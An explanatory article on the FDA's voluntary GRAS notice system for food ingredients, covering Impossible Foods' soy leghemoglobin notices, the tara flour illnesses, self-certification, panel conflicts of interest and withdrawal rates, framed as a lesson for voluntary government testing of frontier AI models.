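# Voluntary premarket safety review: what the FDA's GRAS notices show about government testing of frontier AI

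## What is voluntary premarket review, and how does a GRAS notice work?

Under voluntary premarket review, a company can choose whether to submit a new product for a government safety check before selling it. The United States has had such a system for food ingredients since the late 1990s. A company that considers an ingredient "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) can send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a GRAS notice explaining why, and the agency replies by letter. The company can also sell the ingredient without sending a notice. Governments have more recently begun testing the most capable AI models before release, also with developers' agreement. There is a much longer record for food of how companies behave when review is optional, and the FDA publishes its replies.

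### Four routes to market

The rules for bringing a product to market differ in whether the company has to tell the regulator and whether it has to wait for permission. Under premarket approval, which the US uses for food additives, the company has to do both. It petitions the FDA, and the agency either issues a regulation setting the conditions of safe use or denies the petition. Under the petition rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the agency has 90 days to decide and can extend that to 180.

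Under compulsory notification, a company must tell the agency about its product but does not have to wait for approval. *From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, 2026) describes an FDA proposal of August 2026 that would make notification compulsory for GRAS ingredients, with comments open until 9 December 2026. For now, notification is voluntary. A company may tell the FDA that it has concluded an ingredient is GRAS, and the agency will evaluate its reasoning. A company that reaches the same conclusion without telling anyone has self-certified. The FDA calls this an "independent conclusion of GRAS status" and estimates that at least 1,000 substances are on the market that way.

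| Route | Does the company have to tell the regulator? | Does it have to wait for permission? | Example from US food law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Yes | Yes | Food additive petition |
| Compulsory notification | Yes | No | The August 2026 proposal for GRAS ingredients |
| Voluntary notification | No, but it does | No | GRAS notice |
| Self-certification | No, and it does not | No | Independent conclusion of GRAS status |

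The last two rows are the same in law. A company that notifies the FDA and a company that does not both rely on the same exemption and must meet the same standard of evidence. They differ only in whether anyone at the FDA can review the company's reasoning.

Government testing of frontier AI is closest to the third row. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines such a model before the developer releases it, for instance to see how much it could help with a cyberattack. The two most important public bodies here are CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025 and was called CAISSI by November 2026. UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

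### How the exemption arose

Congress created the GRAS exemption in the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, amid public concern about chemicals in food and with the food industry's support. The FDA recounts this history in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), its final rule on GRAS notices. The amendment required sponsors to demonstrate a substance's safety to the FDA before anyone could put it in food. Read literally, that would have required petitions for vinegar and baking powder, so Congress defined "food additive" in two steps. The first includes any substance whose intended use makes it a component of food or otherwise affects the food's characteristics. The second excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe under the conditions of their intended use. The excluded substances are not food additives, so the approval requirement does not apply to them.

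GRAS status applies to a particular use of a substance, not to the substance itself, so an ingredient can be GRAS in one food at one level and an unapproved additive in another. The exemption applies without any official having to grant it. If a company has wrongly judged a use to be GRAS, the ingredient was an unlawful additive all along, and the FDA can act to stop distribution of the food that contains it.

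Congress also made the exemption available to new ingredients. A substance in common use before 1958 could qualify based on experience with its use, while new ingredients now qualify through "scientific procedures", meaning studies.

In 1959 the FDA published a list of GRAS substances and conceded that it could never list them all. Manufacturers with unlisted ingredients wanted official reassurance, so they asked the agency for "opinion letters". These were informal, did not bind the agency, and often reached only the company that had asked. In 1969 the FDA removed cyclamate sweeteners from the GRAS list after research implicated them in bladder tumours in rats, and President Nixon ordered a re-examination of GRAS substances generally. In 1970 the FDA revoked every opinion letter it had issued. Nixon's review led to a more formal procedure in 1972, the GRAS affirmation petition. A company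 could ask the FDA to affirm that a use was GRAS, and the agency would invite comments, review the evidence and write its finding into the regulations.

Affirmation was slow because every petition required a full rulemaking. According to Food Safety Magazine's *The Final GRAS Regulation* (2017), by the food lawyer George Misko, petitions had piled up by the late 1980s, and petitioners often started selling as soon as the FDA had accepted their papers for filing. The agency then typically did nothing further. On this account, companies were selling during FDA review before the GRAS notice existed, even though the earlier procedure was supposed to end in a binding decision.

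In April 1997 the FDA proposed to stop affirming by regulation that a use of a substance was GRAS. Instead, it would evaluate whether a company's notice gave a sufficient basis for that conclusion, and reply by letter. The proposed text, which survives in FDA's *How to Submit a GRAS Notice*, opened with the words "Any person may notify FDA". A letter was weaker than a regulation but faster to produce, and the FDA argued that a streamlined evaluation would let it look at more substances, and at higher-priority ones.

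The agency then ran the system for eighteen years under the proposal alone. It filed its first notice in 1998 and its 614th for human food by the end of 2015. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the FDA in 2010 to finish the rule. According to Misko, the agency finally did so because of a lawsuit. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued in February 2014 to strike down the 1997 proposal, and in the resulting consent decree the FDA promised a final rule by 31 August 2016. It published the rule on 17 August, and the rule took effect that October.

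The 2016 rule kept the word "may". It abolished affirmation petitions, restated the criteria for GRAS status and set the format and timetable of a notice. It also tightened the handling of withdrawals. During the pilot years, when a company asked the FDA to stop reviewing a notice, the agency usually just repeated the company's reason in its letter. In 2016 the FDA committed to discussing the substantive reasons, and Misko notes that the agency may also refuse a request to stop.

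### The two parts of the standard

To be GRAS, a use has to be safe, and experts have to know that it is.

Safety here means that competent scientists are reasonably certain the substance will do no harm when used as intended. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About GRAS* (2016) applies the same definition to food additives. A company relying on scientific procedures to show that a substance is GRAS needs the same quantity and quality of evidence as a company petitioning for approval of a food additive.

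The two categories differ in the second part, general recognition. An additive petitioner can send the FDA private studies for the agency to review. For a GRAS use, the community of qualified experts judges safety in place of the FDA, so those experts must be able to see the evidence. The data that establish safety must be generally available, which ordinarily means published, and unpublished work can only corroborate the conclusion. The FDA said in its 2016 rule that there is no basis for calling an ingredient GRAS if experts would need a company's trade secrets to conclude that it is safe.

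If taken seriously, this standard makes GRAS status harder to reach than approval in one respect. A company with excellent but unpublished toxicology data could win approval for an additive but could not properly claim GRAS status. Oddly, though, the company can keep its conclusion private even though the evidence for it must be public. The standard doesn't require anyone to announce that they have made a judgement, or to ask the experts whose recognition GRAS status depends on.

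Many companies convene a "GRAS panel", a small group of specialists who give an opinion on the evidence. Several commenters on the rule worried that these panels rely partly on confidential data that the FDA never receives. The FDA answered that a panel's opinion does not by itself create general recognition, and that much depends on whether the wider expert community has access to the evidence the panel reviewed.

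### From the company's conclusion to the FDA's letter

In a GRAS notice, a company informs the FDA that it has already concluded that a use is GRAS. It does not ask the FDA to make that determination. The agency encourages companies to meet with it before submitting a notice, according to FDA's *About the GRAS Notification Program* (2016), but they don't have to.

The notice itself has seven parts, which the current rule, in the eCFR's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS) Notice*, specifies as follows:

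1. Signed statements. The company names the substance and its intended uses, and agrees to let the FDA see and copy the underlying data on request. It also certifies that the notice is "complete, representative, and balanced" and includes unfavourable information known to it.
2. Identity and manufacture: what the substance is, how the company makes it, and what specifications it meets. For a biological source this includes any known toxicants.
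3. Dietary exposure, meaning how much of the substance consumers are likely to eat from all sources, along with any by-products or contaminants.
4. Self-limiting levels of use, for ingredients that would make food unpalatable or unworkable above a certain amount.
5. Evidence of common use in food before 1958, if the company relies on experience instead of studies.
6. A narrative explaining why the use is safe and why experts generally recognise it as safe. Here the company has to discuss data that appear to cut against its conclusion, or state that it knows of none.
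7. A list of the supporting data, marked to show which items are generally available and which are not.

Parts 4 and 5 often do not apply, in which case the company can explain why. Part 6 contains the company's argument. The FDA receives a discussion and a list of the data, and has to ask for the full record if it wants it, so it relies heavily on the company's certification in Part 1 being honest.

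The FDA first evaluates whether to file the notice, then writes to the submitter with either the filing date or its reasons for refusing. Misko points out that the FDA does not post these refusals on its website, though it may release one under the Freedom of Information Act. The website therefore shows only notices that passed this initial evaluation.

The FDA has 180 days from filing to reply to a notice, and can extend this once by 90 days. During that time, its reviewers may ask the company questions, and the company may send amendments to answer them or update its case. The FDA will consider an amendment only if it can do so within the deadline. At any time before the FDA replies, the company may ask it in writing to stop its review, and may later submit a new notice for the same substance.

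The review normally ends in one of three letters:

- A no-questions letter states that the FDA has no questions at this time about the company's conclusion. This is much the commonest outcome, accounting for 961 of the 1,215 notices the agency had closed by March 2025, on the count in FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, its economic analysis of the 2026 proposal.
- An insufficient-basis letter states that the notice does not support the conclusion that the use is GRAS. The FDA sends it in two rather different situations: when the company has left out appropriate data, and when the available data raise doubts about safety.
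- A cease-to-evaluate letter grants the company's request to stop. In plain words, the company has withdrawn.

None of these letters is an order. A company that receives an insufficient-basis letter knows that the FDA finds its case inadequate and would be unwise to keep selling the product, but the letter does not stop sales. To do that, the FDA has to use its ordinary powers over adulterated food, which Reynolds and colleagues list as seizure, injunction and criminal penalties. The agency can also write again later if circumstances warrant, so a no-questions letter may not be final either.

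FDA lists every filed notice in its public *GRAS Notice Inventory*, and a company cannot remove its notice even if it stops the evaluation. Each entry gives the substance, a file number (the "GRN") and a link to the agency's letter. Recent entries include a response of "no questions" for sunflower lecithin (GRN 1267), a finding of insufficient basis for a fungal oil (GRN 1186) and a halted evaluation of Korean red ginseng extract (GRN 1227). The notices themselves are open to disclosure from the day FDA receives them, except for material that the law exempts.

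### GRN 737: the burger that bleeds

Impossible Foods makes a plant-based burger that gets its meaty taste and colour from soy leghemoglobin, a protein from soybean roots. The protein carries heme, the iron-rich molecule that makes blood red. The company produces the protein in a genetically engineered yeast. Few people had knowingly eaten soy leghemoglobin, so the company could not claim that it was commonly used in food before 1958 and had to argue for its safety from studies.

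The FDA received the company's notice on 3 October 2017 and filed it on 26 October as GRN 737. The agency's reply, *GRAS Notice No. GRN 000737*, summarizes the company's case. The company wanted to use the protein at up to 0.8% in ground-beef substitutes "intended to be cooked". Assuming that people would replace all their ground beef with the new product, it estimated that a heavy consumer (the 90th percentile) would eat 6.7 milligrams of the protein per kilogram of body weight a day. It gave several kinds of evidence for safety. People already eat related proteins in sprouted seeds and beans. Computer comparisons found no significant resemblance to known toxins or allergens, and the proteins broke down in simulated stomach fluid. Rats that ate the preparation for 14 and 28 days showed no relevant ill effects even at the highest dose, which was more than a hundred times a heavy consumer's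 estimated intake. A GRAS panel engaged by the company agreed that the use was safe.

These studies are respectable but modest, since the rats were fed for only 28 days. The six amendments Impossible Foods sent between November 2017 and July 2018 reveal more about how the system works. In them, the company clarified the intended use and informed the FDA of the publication status of two scientific articles. Publication mattered because the second half of the GRAS standard requires experts to generally recognise that the substance is safe, which they could not do until the work was generally available. Under an approval system it would hardly matter, because the agency could read the manuscripts.

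The FDA sent a no-questions letter on 23 July 2018. That was 270 days after filing, exactly the 180 days plus the full extension.

The letter covered only that use. When the company wanted to put the protein into imitation pork, fish, nutrition bars and many other products, it submitted a new notice, even though the yeast strain was the same. FDA's *GRAS Notice No. GRN 001202* records that estimated exposure for a heavy consumer had risen about fourfold, to 28 milligrams per kilogram a day, and that the company had added a published 90-day feeding study. In March 2025, the FDA again had no questions.

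### Selling during review, and what the letter is worth

Impossible Foods began selling its burger before it had the FDA's final letter. The burger went on sale in restaurants in 2016, its spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (2018), adding that the company had complied with all federal food-safety rules since 2014. GRN 737 was the company's second notice. It had first gone to the FDA nearly four years before the final letter, Fortune (2018) reported, and withdrew its original notice in November 2015. In August 2017, two advocacy groups, ETC Group and Friends of the Earth, made public an FDA memo which concluded that the company's arguments "were not enough to establish the safety" of the protein. ETC Group demanded that the burgers be taken off the market, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. The company replied that it had tested the burgers and that they were safe. It continued to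 sell them, which was legal as long as it was right about the ingredient.

In its guidance, the FDA tells companies that they may market a GRAS substance without informing the agency, or while it is still evaluating their notice, only if they are correct in concluding that the use is GRAS. Submitting a notice does not affect the right to sell. The company bears the legal risk of being wrong, and people who eat the product in the meantime bear the health risk. One defence of this arrangement is that companies that show the FDA their evidence should not fare worse than those that stay silent, as they would if only notifiers had to wait. But it means that "premarket" review often takes place while the product is already on sale.

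Second, the same guidance states that the FDA's response to a notice "is not an approval". In its reply to Impossible Foods, the agency said it had no questions "at this time", based on the information the company provided and other information available to it. It added that the letter was not an affirmation of GRAS status and that manufacturers remain responsible for the safety of what they sell. A no-questions letter is therefore evidence that government scientists read the company's argument and did not object, which is useful, particularly to a buyer choosing between suppliers. But the FDA has not adopted the conclusion as its own, and a company that cites such a letter to advertise its ingredient as "FDA approved" is claiming an approval the agency expressly withheld.

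Impossible Foods needed FDA approval to sell raw burgers in shops, because the red colour of its protein, soy leghemoglobin, is part of the raw product's appeal and US law has no GRAS exemption for colour additives. The company filed a colour additive petition in 2018, and restaurant sales of the cooked burger continued while the agency considered it. The FDA then amended its regulations to provide for the safe use of soy leghemoglobin as a colour additive in uncooked ground-beef substitutes. It had never made a formal decision of this kind about the cooked burger.

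## What happens when a company never notifies the FDA?

Impossible Foods showed the FDA its evidence, although no law required it to. The company could have kept its conclusion to itself and sold the same cooked burger under the same legal standard, without any government scientist reading the rat studies. Companies that do this leave so little trace that the FDA can only guess how many of their ingredients Americans eat.

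### How many ingredients bypass the FDA

In its economic analysis of the August 2026 proposal, the FDA assumed that companies have self-certified between 1,000 and 3,000 substances now used in human and animal food, and used the midpoint of 2,000 as its main estimate. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study led by Thomas Neltner, a lawyer and persistent critic of the GRAS system. His team interviewed people in the food industry, read public notices and reports, and estimated how many substances were in use without a notice in January 2011. The FDA assumed the upper figure without a study to support it and invited comment.

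Interviews are a poor way to count products that companies have chosen not to report, and these interviews are fifteen years old. The FDA also reached its estimate of about 1,028 companies that don't notify it by assuming that they resemble the companies that do, for instance in how many ingredients each makes. It had little choice, but the two groups differ in whether they notify the FDA, which is the behaviour at issue.

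Two estimates of how many substances go unreported each year provide a rough check on the FDA's range. An earlier FDA estimate had companies declaring 82 new substances GRAS each year and notifying the agency of 64, which leaves 18 unreported. Neltner and Maffini (2023), writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argued in *Secret GRAS determinations may outnumber those FDA reviews* that the unreported number could be as high as 130. They had searched companies' marketing claims for eight weeks and found ten substances advertised as GRAS without a notice. That pace would yield 65 a year, so reaching 130 requires assuming that the search missed half of the unreported substances. Adding 18 a year for fifteen years would bring the 2011 figure to about 1,270, and adding 130 a year would bring it to about 2,950, if nothing left the market. The FDA's range is therefore reasonable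 if the original interviews are reliable, since both ends depend on them.

It also leaves out many flavourings, which go through a separate process. The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association sponsors a standing expert panel that decides whether flavouring substances are GRAS. The panel has evaluated 3,016 substances, of which FDA regulations authorise 1,256 as flavours and prohibit 20. The remaining 1,740 are sold on the basis of the panel's decisions alone. The association informs the FDA of each decision in writing, so the agency knows that these substances exist, but it does not review the decisions. The trade magazine that prints them omits the reasoning and the safety data, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013).

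By March 2025 the FDA had filed 1,309 GRAS notices, 75 of them for animal food. Set against the estimates, that gives the following shares:

| Self-certified substances (assumed) | Notices as a share of notices plus self-certified substances | The same, with the 1,740 flavourings added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 30% | 22% |

These percentages probably overstate how much the FDA has reviewed and accepted. Each notice covers a use, so one substance can account for several notices, as Impossible Foods' protein does. Another 254 notices ended in a withdrawal or an insufficient-basis letter. Counting only the 961 that ended in a no-questions letter lowers the share at the midpoint, excluding flavourings, from 40% to 29%.

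### Who decides that an ingredient is safe

When the FDA does not evaluate an ingredient, the company and whomever it hires judge whether it is safe. Outsiders cannot see who judged a self-certified substance, but the files for notified substances are public. In a study published in JAMA Internal Medicine, Neltner and five co-authors, from the non-profit Pew Charitable Trusts and three universities, examined the 451 notices that companies submitted between 1997 and 2012.

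Neltner and colleagues found that a panel of experts picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made the judgement in 290 cases (64.3%). An employee of the manufacturer made it in 101 cases (22.4%), and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made it in 60 (13.3%). No company used a standing panel chosen by a third party, the option available to industry that the researchers thought least open to conflicts of interest.

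The same few people served on many of the panels. The 290 panels had 1,004 seats, an average of 3.5 each, and 216 people filled them. Ten of those people held 433 of the seats, and at least one of the ten sat on 225 of the panels. One consultant and emeritus professor sat on 128.

Neltner and colleagues did not examine whether any of these people had judged badly, and they acknowledged that a conflict of interest does not prove a biased decision. NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* quoted a critic who replied that the researchers should have been pleased to see a toxicologist of the professor's standing involved so often. The critic has a point, because a company that plans to present its case to the FDA has good reason to hire people who know what the agency's reviewers will ask, and those people will get hired again.

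But that reason disappears when a company does not plan to notify the FDA. No reviewer will test the panel's work, so a lenient panel does the company no harm at that stage. AI companies that hire their own auditors face a similar temptation. The 2013 study cannot show how often companies choose lenient panels, because all 451 conclusions in the sample were ones that companies had chosen to reveal. Self-certifying companies may take more care over their panels, since a panel's report is the only outside opinion they will ever have, but the researchers had no comparable files to check this.

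Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had raised the same worry three years earlier. In its 2010 report, the GAO recommended that the FDA minimise conflicts of interest in companies' GRAS decisions and require "basic information" from every company that reached a GRAS conclusion. The reporting requirement would have stopped companies from certifying their own substances without telling the FDA.

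The FDA's 2016 rule still left notification voluntary. The agency addressed conflicts of interest through nonbinding guidance, which it published as a draft in 2017 and in final form in 2022. Both versions advised companies to disclose financial conflicts, assemble a new panel for each question and keep a panel's organisers off it.

Companies seem to have paid little attention to the FDA's draft advice. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found no difference between panels convened before and after the draft. Seven people held 46% of the seats, and a managing partner of one consulting firm regularly sat on panels her firm had organised. The paper concludes that none of the panels from 2018 to 2020 followed the FDA's advice. That may be too harsh, since the study relied on the notices and a company could have a written conflict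 policy without sending it to the agency, but the overlap between organisers and panel members is harder to explain away.

Even full compliance with the guidance would leave a gap, because it covers only panels. In 43% of those 403 notices, an employee of the company or of its consultant made the GRAS decision without a panel. FDA Law Blog's *Setting the Record Straight on GRAS* points out that GAO's analysis had focused on panel members, though its recommendation spoke of companies' GRAS decisions in general. If the recommendation is read as covering only panels, the FDA did part of what GAO asked, but if it covers all GRAS decisions, the FDA left the most obvious conflict of interest unaddressed, that of a company's own staff certifying its product.

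### When the FDA asks to see the file

The FDA can always ask a company why it concluded that a substance is GRAS. Neltner and colleagues found only one occasion between 1997 and 2012 when the agency asked for a safety determination that no company had submitted. In that case, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, the FDA asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had concluded that this use of caffeine was GRAS. None had. One later submitted a notice, which the FDA found insufficient. The agency sent warning letters to all four companies, which appear to have removed the caffeine.

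Caffeine is GRAS in cola, and the makers may have assumed that this covered their products. It did not, because GRAS status applies to a particular use of an ingredient. The episode also complicates the count above, because outsiders can't tell which unreported ingredients have a careful dossier in a company's files and which have none.

### Tara flour

On 17 June 2022 the FDA learned that several people had fallen ill after eating French Lentil and Leek Crumbles, a frozen substitute for ground beef from Daily Harvest. The company recalled the product six days later. By 21 October the agency had received 393 reports, including 133 hospitalisations, according to the FDA's *Regulatory status and review of available information pertaining to tara protein/flour* (2024), an internal memo later made public. People described stomach pain, jaundice and dark urine, and blood tests pointed to liver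 injury. Liver specialists studied 17 patients, whose symptoms typically began after five days. None of the 17 died or needed a transplant.

Marler (2023), in *Letter to Deputy Commissioner Jones*, gave a higher count of about 470 people sickened. Marler's law firm represented 339 of them, along with 33 people who fell ill after drinking a smoothie from another company, Revive Superfoods. Nearly 40 people across the two outbreaks had their gallbladders removed.

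Inspectors found no pathogens, pesticides or heavy metals at the plant, and the crumbles contained only what was on the label, according to *Ingesting Risk*, by CHLPI, a health-law centre at Harvard. One listed ingredient, tara flour, had almost no history as food. This protein-rich flour is milled from the seed germ of tara, a small Peruvian tree whose pods supply tannins for leather. The seeds also yield tara gum, a well-studied thickener. Daily Harvest publicly named the flour as the cause. The Revive smoothie also contained it.

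Molinos Asociados made the tara flour in Peru, Smirk's imported it, Stonegate manufactured the crumbles and Daily Harvest sold them, according to Marler's *All tara roads lead from Daily Harvest and Revive to Peru*, which reconstructed the chain from the litigation. If the flour was GRAS, none of these companies had to tell the FDA anything. In the summer of 2022, Food Safety News' *A discussion of tara and GRAS status* established that the flour had no GRAS notice, no food additive approval and no public record of an earlier official sanction. A Daily Harvest representative told Consumer Reports that companies in North America had been using tara flour for over a year.

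It is not clear that anyone had formally self-certified tara flour. The FDA's reviewers mention an unpublished rat study that came to light during the investigation, but no GRAS dossier. Companies may have sold it, like the caffeinated drinks, without any documented conclusion that it was safe.

Canada acted first, in September 2023, when its food inspection agency told businesses not to buy or sell tara flour because the health ministry had not assessed it. The FDA's reviewers signed their memo on 10 April 2024. On 15 May, almost 23 months after the recall, the FDA announced that tara flour was not GRAS and was therefore an unapproved additive. By then it had also begun screening for the flour at ports.

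It is still not known whether the flour caused the illnesses. FDA (2024) said it had "found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak". This is surprising because two different foods made with tara flour from the same Peruvian supplier had both preceded liver injuries, which is strong circumstantial evidence that the flour was responsible. How the flour might have caused them is much less certain. One research group gave mice baikiain, an amino acid in the flour, and saw changes in the blood and liver consistent with damage. Another found traces of the metal gadolinium in a separately bought sample and suggested accidental contamination.

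FDA reviewers searched the scientific literature, found 30 distinct publications, and concluded that none supported the safety of eating tara flour. The rat study was too short, used doses that were too low, and was also unpublished. Without adequate evidence, experts could not recognise the flour as safe.

### Would a notice have caught it?

An FDA review would probably have flagged tara flour, because an honest notice could not have shown that it was generally recognized as safe. Little had been published on its composition and nothing on its safety. A reviewer could have run the FDA's 2024 literature search in 2021 and found less. The agency would then have refused to file the notice, sent an insufficient-basis letter or, quite possibly, agreed to a request from the company to stop evaluating it.

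A notice would have exposed the missing evidence even if no one had foreseen liver injury, but testing to fill that gap might well have missed the injury. The baikiain researchers suspected that some people are genetically more sensitive to the flour than others, and a standard feeding study in healthy rats could have found no harm. If contamination of particular batches caused the injuries instead, a notice would have helped only if its specifications had covered the contaminant and the manufacturer had kept to them. A company that responded to the missing evidence by commissioning and publishing a respectable rat study might therefore have obtained a no-questions letter and sold the same flour a few years later.

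Any of the four companies could have submitted a notice and kept selling tara flour during the review, so a notice alone would not have kept it off the market. But the FDA would have had the ingredient on file before the first complaint, and a food company considering tara flour could have looked it up in the public inventory and found either an unfavourable letter or a review still under way.

### The case for self-certification

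Trade groups object to the word "loophole", and they are right on the law, because a company that uses the exemption properly is acting legally. Graham Rigby, president of the American Herbal Products Association, said in August 2026 in NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* that self-certification "is not a loophole" and that it requires independent evaluation by qualified experts, often including several toxicologists.

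Rigby's description is closer to good practice than to what the rules require. Companies have to meet the GRAS standard, but they do not have to convene a panel, and a large minority of the notices filed with the FDA did not involve one. An outside panel that the company selects and pays is also only loosely independent.

A better defense of the system is that a company which self-certifies must document its conclusion to the same technical level as a notice. The FDA's 2016 rule made this clear, according to *FDA’s Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*, an article by The Food Lawyers, a firm that advises ingredient companies. Defenders therefore treat the known failures as cases where a company ignored the standard. The Food Lawyers, though sympathetic to their clients' difficulties, remark sarcastically that the system "works well except when it doesn’t". The defenders do have a point, since tara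 flour was unlawful under the existing rules. But companies apply the standard in private, and the FDA had no way of noticing when one had not applied it.

Trade secrets are the usual explanation for why a careful company would not notify the FDA. The Food Lawyers report that manufacturers will document everything needed to support safety in a private file, but balk at publishing when it would give away a key process. This is understandable for manufacturing details, and the notice procedure lets companies claim confidentiality for material that the law exempts from disclosure. But trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the evidence of safety, which has to be public anyway for the ingredient to be GRAS.

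Defenders can also point to pressures outside the FDA. A company that poisons its customers will face lawsuits and lose its reputation, and food makers that buy its ingredients have good reason to ask for proof of safety before they put their own names on the food. The Food Lawyers note that firms acquiring an ingredient business treat GRAS status as a key assumption of the deal, so the acquirer's lawyers have reason to read the file.

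These pressures are real, but they didn't keep tara flour from reaching consumers, even though three American companies handled it after it left Peru and each could be sued. Liability did work quickly afterwards, because hundreds of people fell ill within days of eating the same product. An ingredient that slightly raised the risk of heart disease over twenty years would produce no such cluster, and no plaintiff could trace an illness to it. Lawsuits therefore work best against acute harms and are less effective against the slow harms that much of toxicology exists to find.

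The last argument against a duty to notify is that the FDA may lack the capacity to handle it. The agency receives roughly 50 notices a year, Daniel Fabricant of the Natural Products Association told NutraIngredients, and a duty to notify could multiply that many times over. Reviewers who have to read about every harmless ingredient have less time for the doubtful ones. How well a compulsory system coped would depend on its design, but the worry helps explain why the FDA tolerated self-certification for so long.

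### What would settle the argument

Both sides currently argue from evidence that cannot settle the question. Critics cite tara flour and caffeinated alcohol, which came to light because people were hurt, but a list of known disasters doesn't give a failure rate. The FDA's public list of uses it has found not to be GRAS, with recent entries such as dinnerware made from palm leaf sheaths, doesn't give one either, because it includes only cases the agency has examined. Defenders cite the many self-certified ingredients that nobody has linked to any harm, which is also weak evidence because nobody monitors most of them. The FDA concedes that it lacks the data to quantify the benefits of compulsory notices, and has asked the public for information on illness and death from unapproved additives.

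A random audit would do much better. The FDA, or a body it trusted, would draw a random sample of self-certified ingredients, ask each company for its file, and have toxicologists with no ties to the industry judge the files by the ordinary GRAS standard. To guard against bias, it could mix in files from past notices without telling the reviewers which those were. The audit would first establish how many companies have a file at all. In the case of the caffeinated drinks, none of the four companies did.

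About 21% of the notices that the FDA had closed by March 2025 ended without a no-questions letter, and those notices came from companies willing to have their work checked. That rate is a benchmark for self-certified files. If those files failed at a similar or lower rate, the trade groups' account of a rigorous private process would look sound. If they failed much more often, the obvious explanation would be that companies don't notify the FDA about their weaker cases. Even a sample of 100 randomly chosen files would be informative, because if all of them passed, the true failure rate would very probably be below about 3%.

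Sampling is difficult because there is no list to sample from. Searching marketing claims, as Neltner and Maffini did, would find only companies that advertise their GRAS status, and those are likely the ones with a file to show.

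## What happens when a company withdraws its notice?

Withdrawing a GRAS notice ends the FDA's review but does not affect the company's right to sell the ingredient. A company that still believes its ingredient is GRAS can market it based on its own conclusion, just as it could have without notifying the agency. Withdrawn notices stay in the FDA's public inventory, so an auditor who wanted to sample self-certified ingredients would have one partial list to start from.

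### How a company stops the review

A company can stop the review at any point before the FDA replies, and can file again later. eCFR's *Steps you may take before FDA responds to your GRAS notice* sets the same rule for animal food. The official term is "cease to evaluate" rather than "withdraw" because federal regulations do not let anyone take back records submitted to the agency. When a commenter on the 2016 rule asked whether companies could have their files returned at their own expense, the FDA refused.

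FDA reviewers who have doubts about a notice tend to contact the company before the agency replies. If the company can settle the matter quickly, for instance by correcting its estimate of how much people will eat, it sends an amendment and may still get a no-questions letter. A new feeding study would take too long, because the FDA has to reply within 270 days. A company that needs one can wait for an insufficient-basis letter, in which the agency publicly explains what is wrong with its case, or it can withdraw its notice.

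An insufficient-basis letter is bad for business because customers may hold it against the supplier. *GRAS Notification Procedure*, an early article on PackagingLaw.com, observed that the FDA's response letters are in practice all a supplier has for marketing its product to food companies. A withdrawal also leaves a public letter, but in that letter the FDA grants the company's request and makes no formal finding.

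*Generally Recognized as Secret* (2014), a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, quotes an FDA officer's note about a company that was considering withdrawing its notice. The company telephoned to ask whether it could withdraw instead of receiving a letter that the notice gave no basis for a GRAS conclusion, and the officer said it could. The company later asked whether it could still sell the product if it withdrew, and the officer said yes. The quotation omits the names of the company and the product, so readers cannot check whether sales continued.

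The officer was right that withdrawal does not make a sale unlawful. But the FDA wrote in 2016 that a cease-to-evaluate letter "signals" that the notice did not provide an adequate basis for the GRAS conclusion. The two positions are consistent if the company changes something after withdrawing. The FDA gives the example of a company that withdraws after reviewers raise concerns about its proposed level of use, then sells the ingredient at a lower level to which the objection no longer applies.

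A company that withdraws its notice and sells the ingredient without changing anything is in a much weaker position. Under the current rule, it has certified that its notice was complete and balanced, so it would be relying on evidence that government reviewers had just found inadequate. The FDA could act against the ingredient, but a withdrawal does not by itself start a case.

The August 2026 proposal would preserve some of the advantage of withdrawing a notice. It includes a temporary short form for ingredients already on sale. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), a company that had withdrawn notices would have to list them on the form, but it could not submit the form at all for a use that had received an insufficient-basis letter.

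### How often companies withdraw

The FDA's economic analysis of that proposal gives the outcome of every notice filed between February 1998 and March 2025. The percentages are shares of the notices filed.

| Outcome | Human food | Animal food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-questions letter | 924 (75%) | 37 (49%) | 961 (73%) |
| Withdrawn | 203 (16%) | 28 (37%) | 231 (18%) |
| Insufficient-basis letter | 17 (1%) | 6 (8%) | 23 (2%) |
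| Pending | 90 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 94 (7%) |
| All notices filed | 1,234 | 75 | 1,309 |

Companies withdrew 19% of the 1,215 notices that are no longer pending. Withdrawals were ten times as common as insufficient-basis letters, so any estimate of how often notices fail depends almost entirely on whether withdrawals count as failures. When the FDA's economists tried to predict how many compulsory notices would fail, they got 2.3% by leaving withdrawals out and 20.9% by assuming that every withdrawn notice lacked sufficient evidence. The higher figure has barely changed in a decade. NRDC found in 2014 that companies had withdrawn, or the FDA had rejected, about one notice in five, according to Food Safety News' *Report Identifies Chemicals Quietly Added to Food Under GRAS*.

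Companies withdraw animal-food notices much more often than human-food ones. One likely reason is that an animal-food notice must address safety both for the animal and for any people who will eat its meat, milk or eggs. Another is that, as the FDA notes, some state feed regulators do not recognise self-certification. A feed company with a weak case therefore has more reason to seek an FDA letter than a similar human-food company, which can choose not to notify the agency. If that is part of the explanation, the withdrawal rate for human food is lower partly because weak cases never reached the FDA. The animal-food numbers are small, though, and that programme only began in 2010.

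Insufficient-basis letters used to be as common as withdrawals. The FDA published counts for human food up to 2015, and subtracting them from the March 2025 totals gives the last row below.

| Period | Notices withdrawn | Insufficient-basis letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 16 | 16 |
| 2003–2009 | 31 | 0 |
| 2010–2015 | 48 | 1 |
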